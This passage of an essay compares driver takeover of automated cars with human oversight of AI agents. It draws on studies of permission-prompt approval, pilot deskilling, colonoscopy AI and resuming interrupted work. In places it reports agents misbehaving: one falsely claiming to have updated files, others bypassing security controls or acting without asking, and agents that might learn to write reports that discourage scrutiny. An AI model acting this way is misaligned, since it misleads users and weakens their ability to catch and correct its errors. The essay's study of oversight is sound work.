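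Longer use seems to have the opposite effect. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2024) of people who were new to Level 2 automation. With prolonged use, participants reported doing more things unrelated to driving and feeling less uncomfortable about not monitoring the car closely. An hour in a traffic jam is too short for much of this to happen.

The experiment also did not test whether the assessors would catch a dangerous silent failure. A slow car and a growing gap are easy to see and leave plenty of time to act. The 43 unprompted takeovers show that the assessors were watching and willing to step in, but the drivers who hit the garbage bag were also watching at the end.

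### Approving one command after another

A permission prompt from an AI agent announces the action the agent is about to take. But the prompt looks much the same whether the action is harmless or would delete a database, so the user still has to find the error. In this respect, the user is closer to a Level 2 driver than to someone responding to a takeover request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people do this. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.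 Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. The share who did so was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The fall may well reflect a loss of vigilance, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who get through fifty prompts may be those who click quickly, and they might have missed the command at the start too. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the command late or how it chose when to show it. To separate loss of vigilance from differences between people, an experimenter could randomly assign the planted command to an early or a late prompt and count everyone, including those whose sessions ended before the command appeared.

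Even at the start of a session, about 83 per cent of the testers approved the dangerous command, so prolonged watching explains only a small part of the problem. Lack of time does not easily explain it either, because a permission prompt normally stays on the screen until the user answers it, whereas Victor's drivers had about three seconds to act after the car in front moved aside. More likely, the testers either did not read the command or assumed that an agent working on a routine task would not propose anything harmful. The test cannot show which, because it recorded only whether they approved.

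People would probably do better in their own work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also had an interest in human reviewers doing badly, since it published the result in support of its own product, an automatic check that replaces most of the prompts. But even if people working on their own projects caught three times the 13.6 per cent that the testers caught, they would still miss more than half of such commands.

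Anthropic also reports that people approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in real use, and suggests that many of them approve by reflex. The figure is weak evidence for that, because if one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent. Careless people would have a high approval rate with any agent, but careful people would have one too if the agent were good.

Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans for whole tasks. They may check plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and each one matters more. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. They may reject one because it is too complicated or because they have changed their mind, whereas with a command that lists some files they only have to decide whether it is safe. The gap between 3 and 39 per cent does at least show that users of this agent don't simply approve whatever it proposes.

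People's settings are clearer evidence that they grow tired of prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off altogether, which means the people in them had stopped reviewing prompts rather than become worse at it.

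### When the prompts disappear

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to make this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, with an automatic check replacing the user's approval. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system goes back to asking for approval.

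The user no longer approves each step and has to watch for trouble instead. Approval was a poor safeguard, but it gave the user a moment to look at every action. Now the user has to decide when to look, and an agent that is working well gives few reasons to, just as a car that stays in its lane gives the driver few reasons to check the mirrors. If the automatic check lets a harmful action through, the failure is silent, so it matters a great deal how often users interrupt an agent without a prompt.

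The prompts that remain may get more attention. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, two of which are dangerous. A user who must approve every action finds something wrong once in 500 prompts. If the check sends the user only 20 actions, including one of the dangerous ones, the user finds something wrong once in 20 prompts and has a much better reason to read them. But the other dangerous action goes ahead without anyone looking at it, unless the check blocks it.

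A user who gets a prompt of this kind also knows less about what the agent has been doing than one who has approved every step, even carelessly. Anthropic promotes the new default partly because it lets people leave the agent running for hours on large tasks. A user who returns after two hours to a question about one command is out of the loop, like the driver who was reading when the chime sounded.

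Anthropic's test measured how people answer prompts, so it cannot show how well they would notice trouble without being prompted. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers are using. That is sensible if they review a few important actions carefully, but the company's results suggest that they will miss most of the dangerous ones if they go back to approving a long series of prompts.

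### Failures that users expect to miss

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked which failures users think they would notice. They collected complaints from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and sorted them into 23 types of failure. They then recruited 73 experienced users, most of whom worked in software engineering or research. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the types and rated each failure from 1 to 5 on how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

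Participants tended to think that the types they rated as more serious would be harder to notice. Across the 23 types, the rank correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. The serious types they expected to be hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and reporting work the agent had not done.

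One Reddit user's agent falsely reported that it had updated 15 files, and the user later discovered that one of them had not changed. The booking agent could likewise report that the hotel is booked for the right week when it is not. A driver who wonders whether the car has detected an obstacle can look at the road, but a user who relies on the agent's own account may be told, falsely, that all is well. Some participants had learned to check directly, including one who described reviewing the actual changes to the code "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

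These ratings are perceptions, since nobody in the study had to find a failure, and each type had only 14 to 17 raters. The correlation may also exaggerate how well the worst failures stay hidden, because people may judge a failure more serious because they think they would not notice it. For example, an agent that wastes an hour every day without anyone realising seems worse than one that wastes an hour in plain sight. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to plant failures of known severity in users' own tasks and count how many the users catch.

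Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so those who had one and missed it would count as inexperienced. This also affects the figures for how common each type is. Only one of 14 raters said an agent had ever exposed their private information, which may mean that such exposure is rare or that the other 13 would not have known about it.

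## Losing the skill to do the task by hand

People who stop doing a task by hand may become worse at it over months or years. A driver could then look up in time, understand the traffic, and still handle the car badly for lack of practice. The unsteady steering in the first half-minute after a takeover is a different problem, because it goes away on its own.

Studies of pilots suggest that thinking skills, such as keeping track of a plan or diagnosing a fault, decline more than manual skills. The evidence on AI tools is newer and more limited. The best experiment shows that people learn less when an AI helps them, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

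### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants, where operators watch an automated process and take over when something goes wrong. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that were too difficult to automate. The operators then get the rare, hard cases, but they no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them.

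The argument has four premises, and each could be true or false regardless of the others:

- Manual skill fades without use. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting. One who is out of practice overshoots, and then cannot tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.
- Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.
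- Later generations never acquire the skill. Many operators in 1983 had run their plants by hand before the automation arrived, but their successors would not have done so.
- The remaining cases need more skill than usual, because operators take over when something is already wrong.

Researchers have studied pilots to test the claims about fading skill and knowledge, and have begun to study people who use AI assistants to test the claim about newcomers. Whether the remaining cases are harder depends on why the automation stops. They are harder when an engine fault stops it, but an agent may stop at a payment page because its designers want the user to make the payment, which is easy to do.

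Bainbridge distinguished losing a skill from not knowing what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. That would help a skilled operator who has been away, but would not restore a faded skill.

Driving provides almost no evidence on lost skill, because few people have used Level 3 cars for long, and those who did still had to drive by hand on most roads. Airline pilots, by contrast, have used automation for much of their careers.

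### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, 73 per cent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. This computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point to the next.

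The 16 pilots flew first with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them which way to move the controls, and then by hand without that display. Only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display.

The pilots still flew fairly well. During the arrival, with neither aid, they strayed from the course once in 48 assignments, missed the altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 48 and missed the speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48. With the autopilot on, the counts were 0, 1 and 4, and the differences were not statistically significant. Speed control was less reliable when the pilots had to abandon a landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets.

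Pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and a paper chart. None of them had practised this recently.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
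| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Identify the point where they must abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the flight without such an error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, as their success with the beacon shows, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four of them read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

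Casner and colleagues also disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults. Nearly every pilot noticed each fault and said so, but many responded poorly. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, although a working altimeter was in view. When all the airspeed readings became wrong, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of them triggered it at least four times.

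These results support Bainbridge's claim about knowledge better than her claim about manual skill. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure a decline, and the pilots may never have been very good at diagnosing faults. In an older experiment that they cite, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), pilots trained to proficiency and were tested again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills held up, but their memory for procedures and their ability to visualise the aircraft's position deteriorated significantly. However, they had stopped flying altogether, which is a more drastic change than supervising an autopilot.

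What pilots do while the automation is on may matter as much as how often they use it. An experimenter asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow the computer's work closely and lose them if they ignore it. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.83. People whose minds wander may also make more errors even if they have lost no skill.

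### More automation, worse recovery

If automation leaves people unprepared, those who give up more of a task should do worse when they get it back. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including two by Endsley and her colleagues on the loss of awareness. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and calculated the rank correlation with each outcome. A correlation of 1 means the outcome always rises with automation, and −1 means it always falls.

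| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus improved routine work but made recovery from failure worse. The harm seemed to begin when the automation chose what to do instead of only gathering and interpreting information. In experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. If so, an agent that lists five hotels with their cancellation rules leaves its user better prepared for a failure than one that picks a hotel.

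The location of the boundary is less certain than one might conclude from the −0.90, because only two of the six experiments that crossed it measured how people performed after a failure. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

The meta-analysis supports Bainbridge's conclusion but doesn't show that lost skill is the cause. Most participants were students who had just learned an artificial task, so they had no long-held skill to lose. They probably recovered badly because they had not been following what was going on.

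### Learning a skill with AI help

A person who learns a task with an AI from the start resembles Bainbridge's later generation of operators. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how well developers learn under these conditions. The study recruited 52 professional developers and put 26 in each group, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex. Everyone solved two programming problems as quickly as possible with the code library Trio, one group using an assistant based on GPT-4o and the other using only documentation and web search (The Decoder, *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*).

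Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had used. Those who had worked with AI scored about 50 per cent and the others about 65 per cent, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. Given the published effect size, the true gap could plausibly be from 1 to 7 points. The AI group had not been significantly faster at the task.

Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, so differences in talent or motivation are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a developer needs when an agent's code fails. But the experiment covered only one short session with an older chat assistant, followed immediately by the quiz. It does not show whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice, and it did not test developers who already know a library and then let an agent write the code.

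How people use the help seems to matter. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, participants who delegated the coding entirely gained some productivity but learned less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People solved the puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. However, participants chose when to ask, so those who asked may have been the ones who found the puzzles hardest.

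A larger observational study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of two major contests. The contests may select people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising.

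*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such findings are hard to extend to whole professions. Companies' usage data cover millions of people but show them using skills they already have, while controlled experiments can measure learning only in small groups. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

### Endoscopists without their AI

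Evidence that experienced people lose a skill through using AI comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked in both periods. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

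The study's design makes it hard to say why the rate fell. The centres randomly switched the AI on or off by date, but every centre introduced it, so there were no doctors without AI for comparison. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. This freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

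A change in the patients may explain the fall in unaided detection. In the second period, doctors working with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first period. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the second-period rates would be low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The AI-assisted rate was not significantly lower than the earlier unaided rate, so the comparison casts doubt on a loss of skill but does not rule it out.

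Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years in medicine to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues use this point to argue that the doctors' skills would not have drifted for other reasons, but it is equally a reason to doubt that AI caused a loss of skill. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be a change of habit and perhaps easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

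According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a longer study by Okumura and colleagues (2025) found no decline in unaided detection after the AI arrived, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. It was also observational, and its team included developers of the AI. Together, the two studies leave open whether using AI makes experienced doctors worse at detection without it.

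### Does overseeing agents erode oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user needs knowledge of the task and critical judgement to catch an agent's errors, but practises both less as the agent does more. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agents learn to produce reports that discourage scrutiny.

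This position paper presents no new data, and the studies above support some of its claims better than others. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is good evidence that newcomers who rely on AI learn less of what they would need to check its work. The evidence that experts lose skills they already had is weaker, and consists mainly of the findings on pilots and the contested fall in detection. None of these studies measured how well people oversee an agent before and after months of doing so. Habitual approval of permission prompts does not show that developers have lost skill, because a skilled developer can also approve prompts without reading them.

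The study of pilots gives some reason to doubt the slogan, because the pilots who paid closer attention to the flight made fewer errors once the automation was gone. If attention explains this, attentive oversight may help preserve skill, and the damage comes from overseeing without paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that few people stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

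One reply to their argument is that people can practise in the time automation frees, but this probably helps only if someone schedules the practice. Casner and colleagues point out that a stated purpose of cockpit automation is to give pilots more time to follow the flight, but not all the pilots they studied used the time that way. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5 per cent when they navigated themselves.

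Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. The Polish doctors had something close to this rotation, because 47 per cent of the examinations counted in the second period were done without AI. If they did lose skill, working without AI about half the time was not enough to prevent it.

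What people practise also matters. Pilots who said their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators need to practise general ways of solving problems. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

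Another reply is that a good enough tool makes up for the lost skill. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) describes a US study that randomised whole facilities rather than individual patients. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies and that detection rose among doctors of every skill level where the devices were available. The comparison facilities had not received the devices, so reliance on them cannot have lowered detection there and made the benefit look larger than it was.

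Whether the gain outweighs a loss of skill depends on how often people work unaided. Suppose AI raises detection from 28.4 to 36.5 per cent when it is on, in line with the pooled trials, while unaided detection falls to 22.4 per cent. Overall detection then improves if

share of examinations with AI × 36.5 + share without AI × 22.4 > 28.4

This is true once doctors use AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. The calculation assumes that the unaided examinations are no harder than the rest. That is reasonable when a clinic switches the AI off by date, but not when a developer takes over because the agent could not fix a fault. A better agent would lead to fewer such takeovers, but the remaining faults would probably be harder, and the developer would have had less practice at fixing them. Fading skill matters much less for the man with the hotel booking, because anyone who can read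 the form can finish it.

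## Which driving findings carry over to agent tasks

The man with the half-finished hotel booking has far more time to take over than a driver does but can see far less of what he needs to know. He does not know which hotels the agent rejected or whether it has already reserved a room elsewhere.

### The driver's task and the user's

The table compares taking over from a Level 3 car with taking over from an agent that works in a browser or edits files.

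| | Driver | User of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a deadline? | Yes, often a few seconds | Rarely, once the agent has stopped |
| Is it safe to pause? | Only where the car can stop safely | Usually, unless the agent is in the middle of an action |
| Is the current state visible? | Mostly, through the windscreen and mirrors | Partly, one page or file at a time |
| Does the history matter? | Little | A great deal |
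| Can the person undo an action? | A lane change, but not a collision | Most edits, but often not a payment, a deletion or a sent message |
| Has the person ever had the skill? | Yes, to get a licence | Not always |
| Can the person instruct instead of taking over? | Hardly ever in an emergency | Almost always |

A driver has to understand the situation and respond to it in the same few seconds, and braking to a halt in the fast lane may cause a crash. An agent's user can press stop first and then find out what has happened, which is often sensible.

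The user faces a deadline when a running agent is about to do something irreversible, such as emailing the wrong person. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users stop an agent early to avoid mistakes, especially ones they could not recover from. These users have to notice the problem before the agent takes its next step, much as a Level 2 driver has to notice that the car is drifting. The driving evidence should fit this situation better than any other in agent use.

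People can also intervene without doing the work themselves. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes pausing an automated process, taking detailed control of it, and changing the data or rules it works with. In one example, a car that is parking itself is about to roll onto the soil around a tree. The driver can take the wheel or tell the car to turn earlier this time. Parking is slow enough for either, but on a motorway nobody has time to give the car instructions, so the takeover experiments tested people who steered and braked themselves. A user who tells an agent to "find a refundable room" doesn't have to operate the booking site, but does need to know enough to give the right instruction.

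Herrmann also separates real-time control, as in a car, from decisions about single cases, such as whether to replace a pump that a monitoring system has flagged. An agent's user may have to do both, for example stopping a running agent at the right time and checking the hotel it has chosen. The driving studies contain little about decisions on single cases.

Everyone who legally takes over a car has passed a driving test, but people often use agents for things they cannot do themselves. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. One of them, who had no technical background, could not judge what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it." Such a user can stop a coding agent or ask it to try again, but cannot finish the program by hand. Takeover experiments don't cover this situation because all their participants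 can drive.

### What a driver can see and a user cannot

The right manoeuvre when a driver takes over depends on where everything is and how it is moving. If two cars reach the roadworks at the same speed, in the same lane and with the same van behind them, the right manoeuvre is the same for both drivers, even if one car has been driving itself for five minutes and the other for two hours. All the drivers need to know about the past is how the van moved during the few seconds it takes to judge its speed.

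Suppose two agents stop at identical payment pages. One has only searched for hotels. The other has already reserved a room at a hotel too far from the station and has not cancelled it. Paying is fine in the first case, but in the second it will leave the user with two rooms.

The user may also need to know why the agent did something. If it chose a non-refundable room because no other room fitted the budget, switching to a refundable one will break the budget. If it just took the cheapest room, there may be a refundable one for a few euros more. Herrmann argues that drivers need this kind of knowledge too, and that a driver who rescues the tree should know whether the car cannot recognise soil or merely has a dirty camera. But that driver can save the tree at once and look into the cause later, whereas the user needs to know the reason before deciding about the room.

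This is the main difference between the two tasks, although it is one of degree. An agent's actions usually leave some evidence, such as a confirmation email for the other hotel. The man could find it, but only if he suspected it existed. Agents also display a trace, a running record of their reasoning and actions, but most of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed found traces illegible. Ten of the 12 often watched the agent to catch errors, and one said, "I don't know what it's doing." All 12 worked at one large technology company, so people who use agents less may find traces even harder to follow.

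Like people supervising AI agents, people in charge of vehicles cannot always see what matters. The pilot of a Boeing 747 that plunged over the Pacific did not know that the autopilot had been masking an engine problem. Findings from cockpits may therefore apply to agents better than findings from cars do, at least in cases like this.

### Going back to interrupted work

Driving studies say little about remembering how far a task has got, but psychologists have studied it in people who return to a computer task after an interruption. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain it by how active a goal is in memory. A goal here is an intention, such as comparing the cancellation rules next, and memory returns whichever goal is most active at that moment. Its activation, leaving aside cues, depends on how often the person has thought of it and how long ago they formed it:

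activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the number of seconds since they formed it. During an interruption, T grows while n stays the same, so the goal becomes less active than the newer goals of the interrupting task. To recall the goal, the person needs a cue, such as a half-filled field on the screen. They must have linked the cue to the goal before the interruption, and it must be there when they return.

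Each doubling of T lowers activation by 0.35, so people forget quickly at first, then more slowly. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested interruptions of up to a minute and found that people took longer to resume after longer or more demanding ones. Monk and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no effect of duration because their interruptions lasted 30 seconds or more, by which time most of the forgetting had happened. If so, an agent's user who has been away for 40 minutes may remember their intentions about as well as one who has been away for 20.

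A warning gives people time to form the link between goal and cue. In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003), 17 people planned missions in a computer game while researchers interrupted them 30 times with another task lasting about 30 seconds. Eight of them got a warning eight seconds before each interruption and used it to prepare, for example by saying aloud what they would do when they got back. At first they resumed about four seconds sooner than the others, which was less time than the warning took. By the second of three sessions the difference was no longer significant, because the people without a warning had become faster.

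These delays are short because the experimenters put participants straight back into the original task, whereas people in an office choose when to return. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 employees at their organisation for two weeks. After an email alert, the employees spent an average of nine and a half minutes in email and other programs before going back to any of the windows they had left. When they had answered the alert at once, they took another 16 and a half minutes to resume the interrupted task.

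Employees spent much of that time on other activities, so it does not measure how long people need to remember what they were doing. The average may also be too low, because it probably leaves out many of the slowest returns. After 27 per cent of alerts, employees began returning to their tasks but two hours later had still not resumed work in the window they had been using before the alert. Including those cases would make the average at least 32 minutes.

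Programmers, too, rarely resume work immediately. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. In sessions where they edited code, programmers made their first edit within a minute 10 per cent of the time and after more than half an hour about 30 per cent of the time. For 12 of the programmers, the logs also recorded where in the code they had looked. These programmers made their first edit without looking anywhere else in only about 7 per cent of sessions. Programmers may have spent some of the delay testing or planning new work, but the logs did not record what they were trying to do.

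In all these studies, people were returning to work they had done themselves. An agent's user remembers the purpose of the task, but the comparisons the agent made were never in the user's memory, so no cue can bring them back. In a survey of 371 programmers, DeLine and Parnin (2010, *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*) found that programmers rely heavily on their own notes when they resume interrupted work. An agent's user has no notes on the agent's comparisons unless the agent wrote some.

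The agent also changes the screen while it works. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving simple puzzles. People resumed faster if they had a chance to take in visual cues before the interruption, but changing those cues afterwards made resuming harder. A user who leaves an agent on a list of hotels and returns to a payment form no longer sees the cues that were there before. The study did not involve agents, but it gives a reason to expect that users will find it harder to resume a task that has progressed in their absence than one that has not changed.

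A user might therefore need at least as long to understand an agent's work as to resume their own. But a good written summary may be more useful than a user's memory of their own work, since people also forget why they did things. The user may also not need to understand much, because the agent often stops at an easy step. The studies of interrupted work are a reasonable guide when a user has to continue a complicated task from a raw trace, but not when they only have to type in a card number.

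### How far an agent gets while its user reads

An agent keeps working while its user is away, unlike an interrupted report, which stays where its writer left it. Users leave agents unattended even during short waits. Pu and colleagues asked 16 people to build small web tools or make videos with commercial agents and to behave as they normally would while waiting. Without any special support, they spent 35 per cent of the waiting time in other browser tabs, although the median wait was only 76 seconds.

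The web-agent data from Guo and colleagues give a rough idea of the pace. On a set of standard tasks, the agent took an average of 93.1 seconds for 7.1 steps, such as clicking a link or filling in a field. That is about 13 seconds a step. If the agent keeps running while its user spends 20 seconds reading the screen, it takes one or two further steps. If the user is away for ten minutes, it takes about 46:

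600 seconds / 13.1 seconds per step = 46 steps

Any estimate for a ten-minute run is an extrapolation, because the tasks in this dataset were much shorter. The agent also checked with its user as it worked, so an agent that never asks may be faster.

Most of the 46 steps will be harmless. Suppose that one step in 50, at random, does something the user cannot undo. The chance that the agent has taken at least one such step is 4 per cent after two steps and about 60 per cent after 46. A user who reads for 20 seconds before pressing stop therefore risks little on average, but risks a great deal if the next step is the payment.

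The user who returns after ten minutes also has a backlog to read. If understanding a step takes five seconds, 46 steps take almost four minutes. Unless the user pauses the agent, it adds new steps in the meantime, and the total time to catch up is

backlog × reading time per step / (1 − reading time per step / agent's time per step)

This comes to 46 × 5 / (1 − 5/13.1) seconds, or a little over six minutes. If the agent were twice as fast, catching up would take about 32 minutes, and if each step took longer to read than to carry out, the user would never catch up. A driver has no such backlog, because traffic from ten minutes ago no longer matters.

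A paused agent takes no further steps, but the situation it was working on can still change. While the man reads the trace, the conference organiser may reply with new dates, another guest may take the room, or its price may rise while the form on his screen still shows the old one. How much this matters depends on the task. Tidying up a folder can wait until tomorrow, but pausing an agent that was answering customers' emails leaves people waiting.

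### Findings that do not carry over

**Takeover times in seconds** should not carry over. The average of 2.72 seconds comes mostly from experiments in which drivers had a reason to hurry because the car was moving. The employees in Iqbal and Horvitz's logs had no such reason. For 41 per cent of email alerts, they switched to their email program within 15 seconds, taking two seconds on average. For the rest, they took seven and a half minutes. People can evidently turn to a new task about as fast as a driver can, but without a deadline they often choose not to. Summala drew the same distinction for drivers.

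Even if ten seconds is ample for drivers, it may not be enough for an agent's user, because the time drivers take depends on urgency. Agent users probably also take longer when they have more time, but the amount by which drivers slow down probably doesn't carry over.

**The handheld-device effect** has little bearing on agent tasks. A user may also have to put down a phone, but losing a second hardly matters if they then need several minutes to read a trace. What they were doing on the phone could matter more. One person told Pu and colleagues that opening Twitter during a wait took up more time than they intended, and this would probably have happened on a laptop too.

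**Unsteady steering** has no close equivalent in agent tasks. Drivers in Russell's study had to relearn the steering, but a keyboard and mouse work the same way after an agent has used the browser. A user may well make mistakes after stepping in, but these will come from not knowing what the agent has done or how the website works, so practising hand movements will not prevent them.

### Five predictions

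The findings that should carry over are about attention, expectation and understanding. They lead to five predictions that researchers could test on agent users.

1. **Many users will act before they understand what the agent has done.** Gold and colleagues' drivers put their hands on the wheel well before they checked a mirror. To test the prediction, an experimenter could stop an agent partway through a task and let the user continue. At the first click that changes something, the experimenter would ask what the agent had already done. Many users should get at least one answer wrong that bears on that click, even with unlimited time. Confidence is moderate. Drivers act early partly because they have to, and a user with no deadline could read first. But a form with a "pay" button invites a click, and reading a trace is tedious.

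2. **Errors will cluster in the first few actions after a user steps in.** Merat and colleagues' drivers took up to 40 seconds to steady the car after taking over. For agent users, researchers should count actions rather than seconds. They also need a comparison group who did the earlier steps themselves and have reached the same point, because users may tend to step in where the task is hard for anyone. Confidence is low to moderate. Part of the driving result may come from relearning the steering, which does not apply here. A misunderstanding about the agent's earlier work could also cause an error much later, for example when the man travels to the wrong hotel.

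3. **Users will miss silent failures that are in plain view, and will miss more of them if they trust the agent.** More than a quarter of Victor and colleagues' drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, and Körber and colleagues found more collisions when they had raised drivers' trust. Researchers could plant visible errors in an agent's work and randomly assign users to an agent that had been either reliable or unreliable until then. Confidence is high that users will miss many of the errors, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even when a prompt showed it to them. It is moderate for the effect of trust, because a user has more time than a driver to realise that the agent is not going to correct itself.

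4. **A few users will take many times longer than the typical user to respond when an agent stops and asks for help.** In Li and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of the younger drivers' takeover times was half the mean. On a log-normal estimate, the slowest 5 per cent took at least 2.2 times as long as the median driver. Among Iqbal and Horvitz's employees, the standard deviation of the time to resume work after promptly answering an email alert was 1.65 times the mean, and the same calculation gives a ratio of 6.6. For agent users working on their own tasks, the ratio should be at least five. Confidence is high, because nothing forces the slowest users to respond at all. In a laboratory, where people have nothing else to do, the ratio would probably be much lower.

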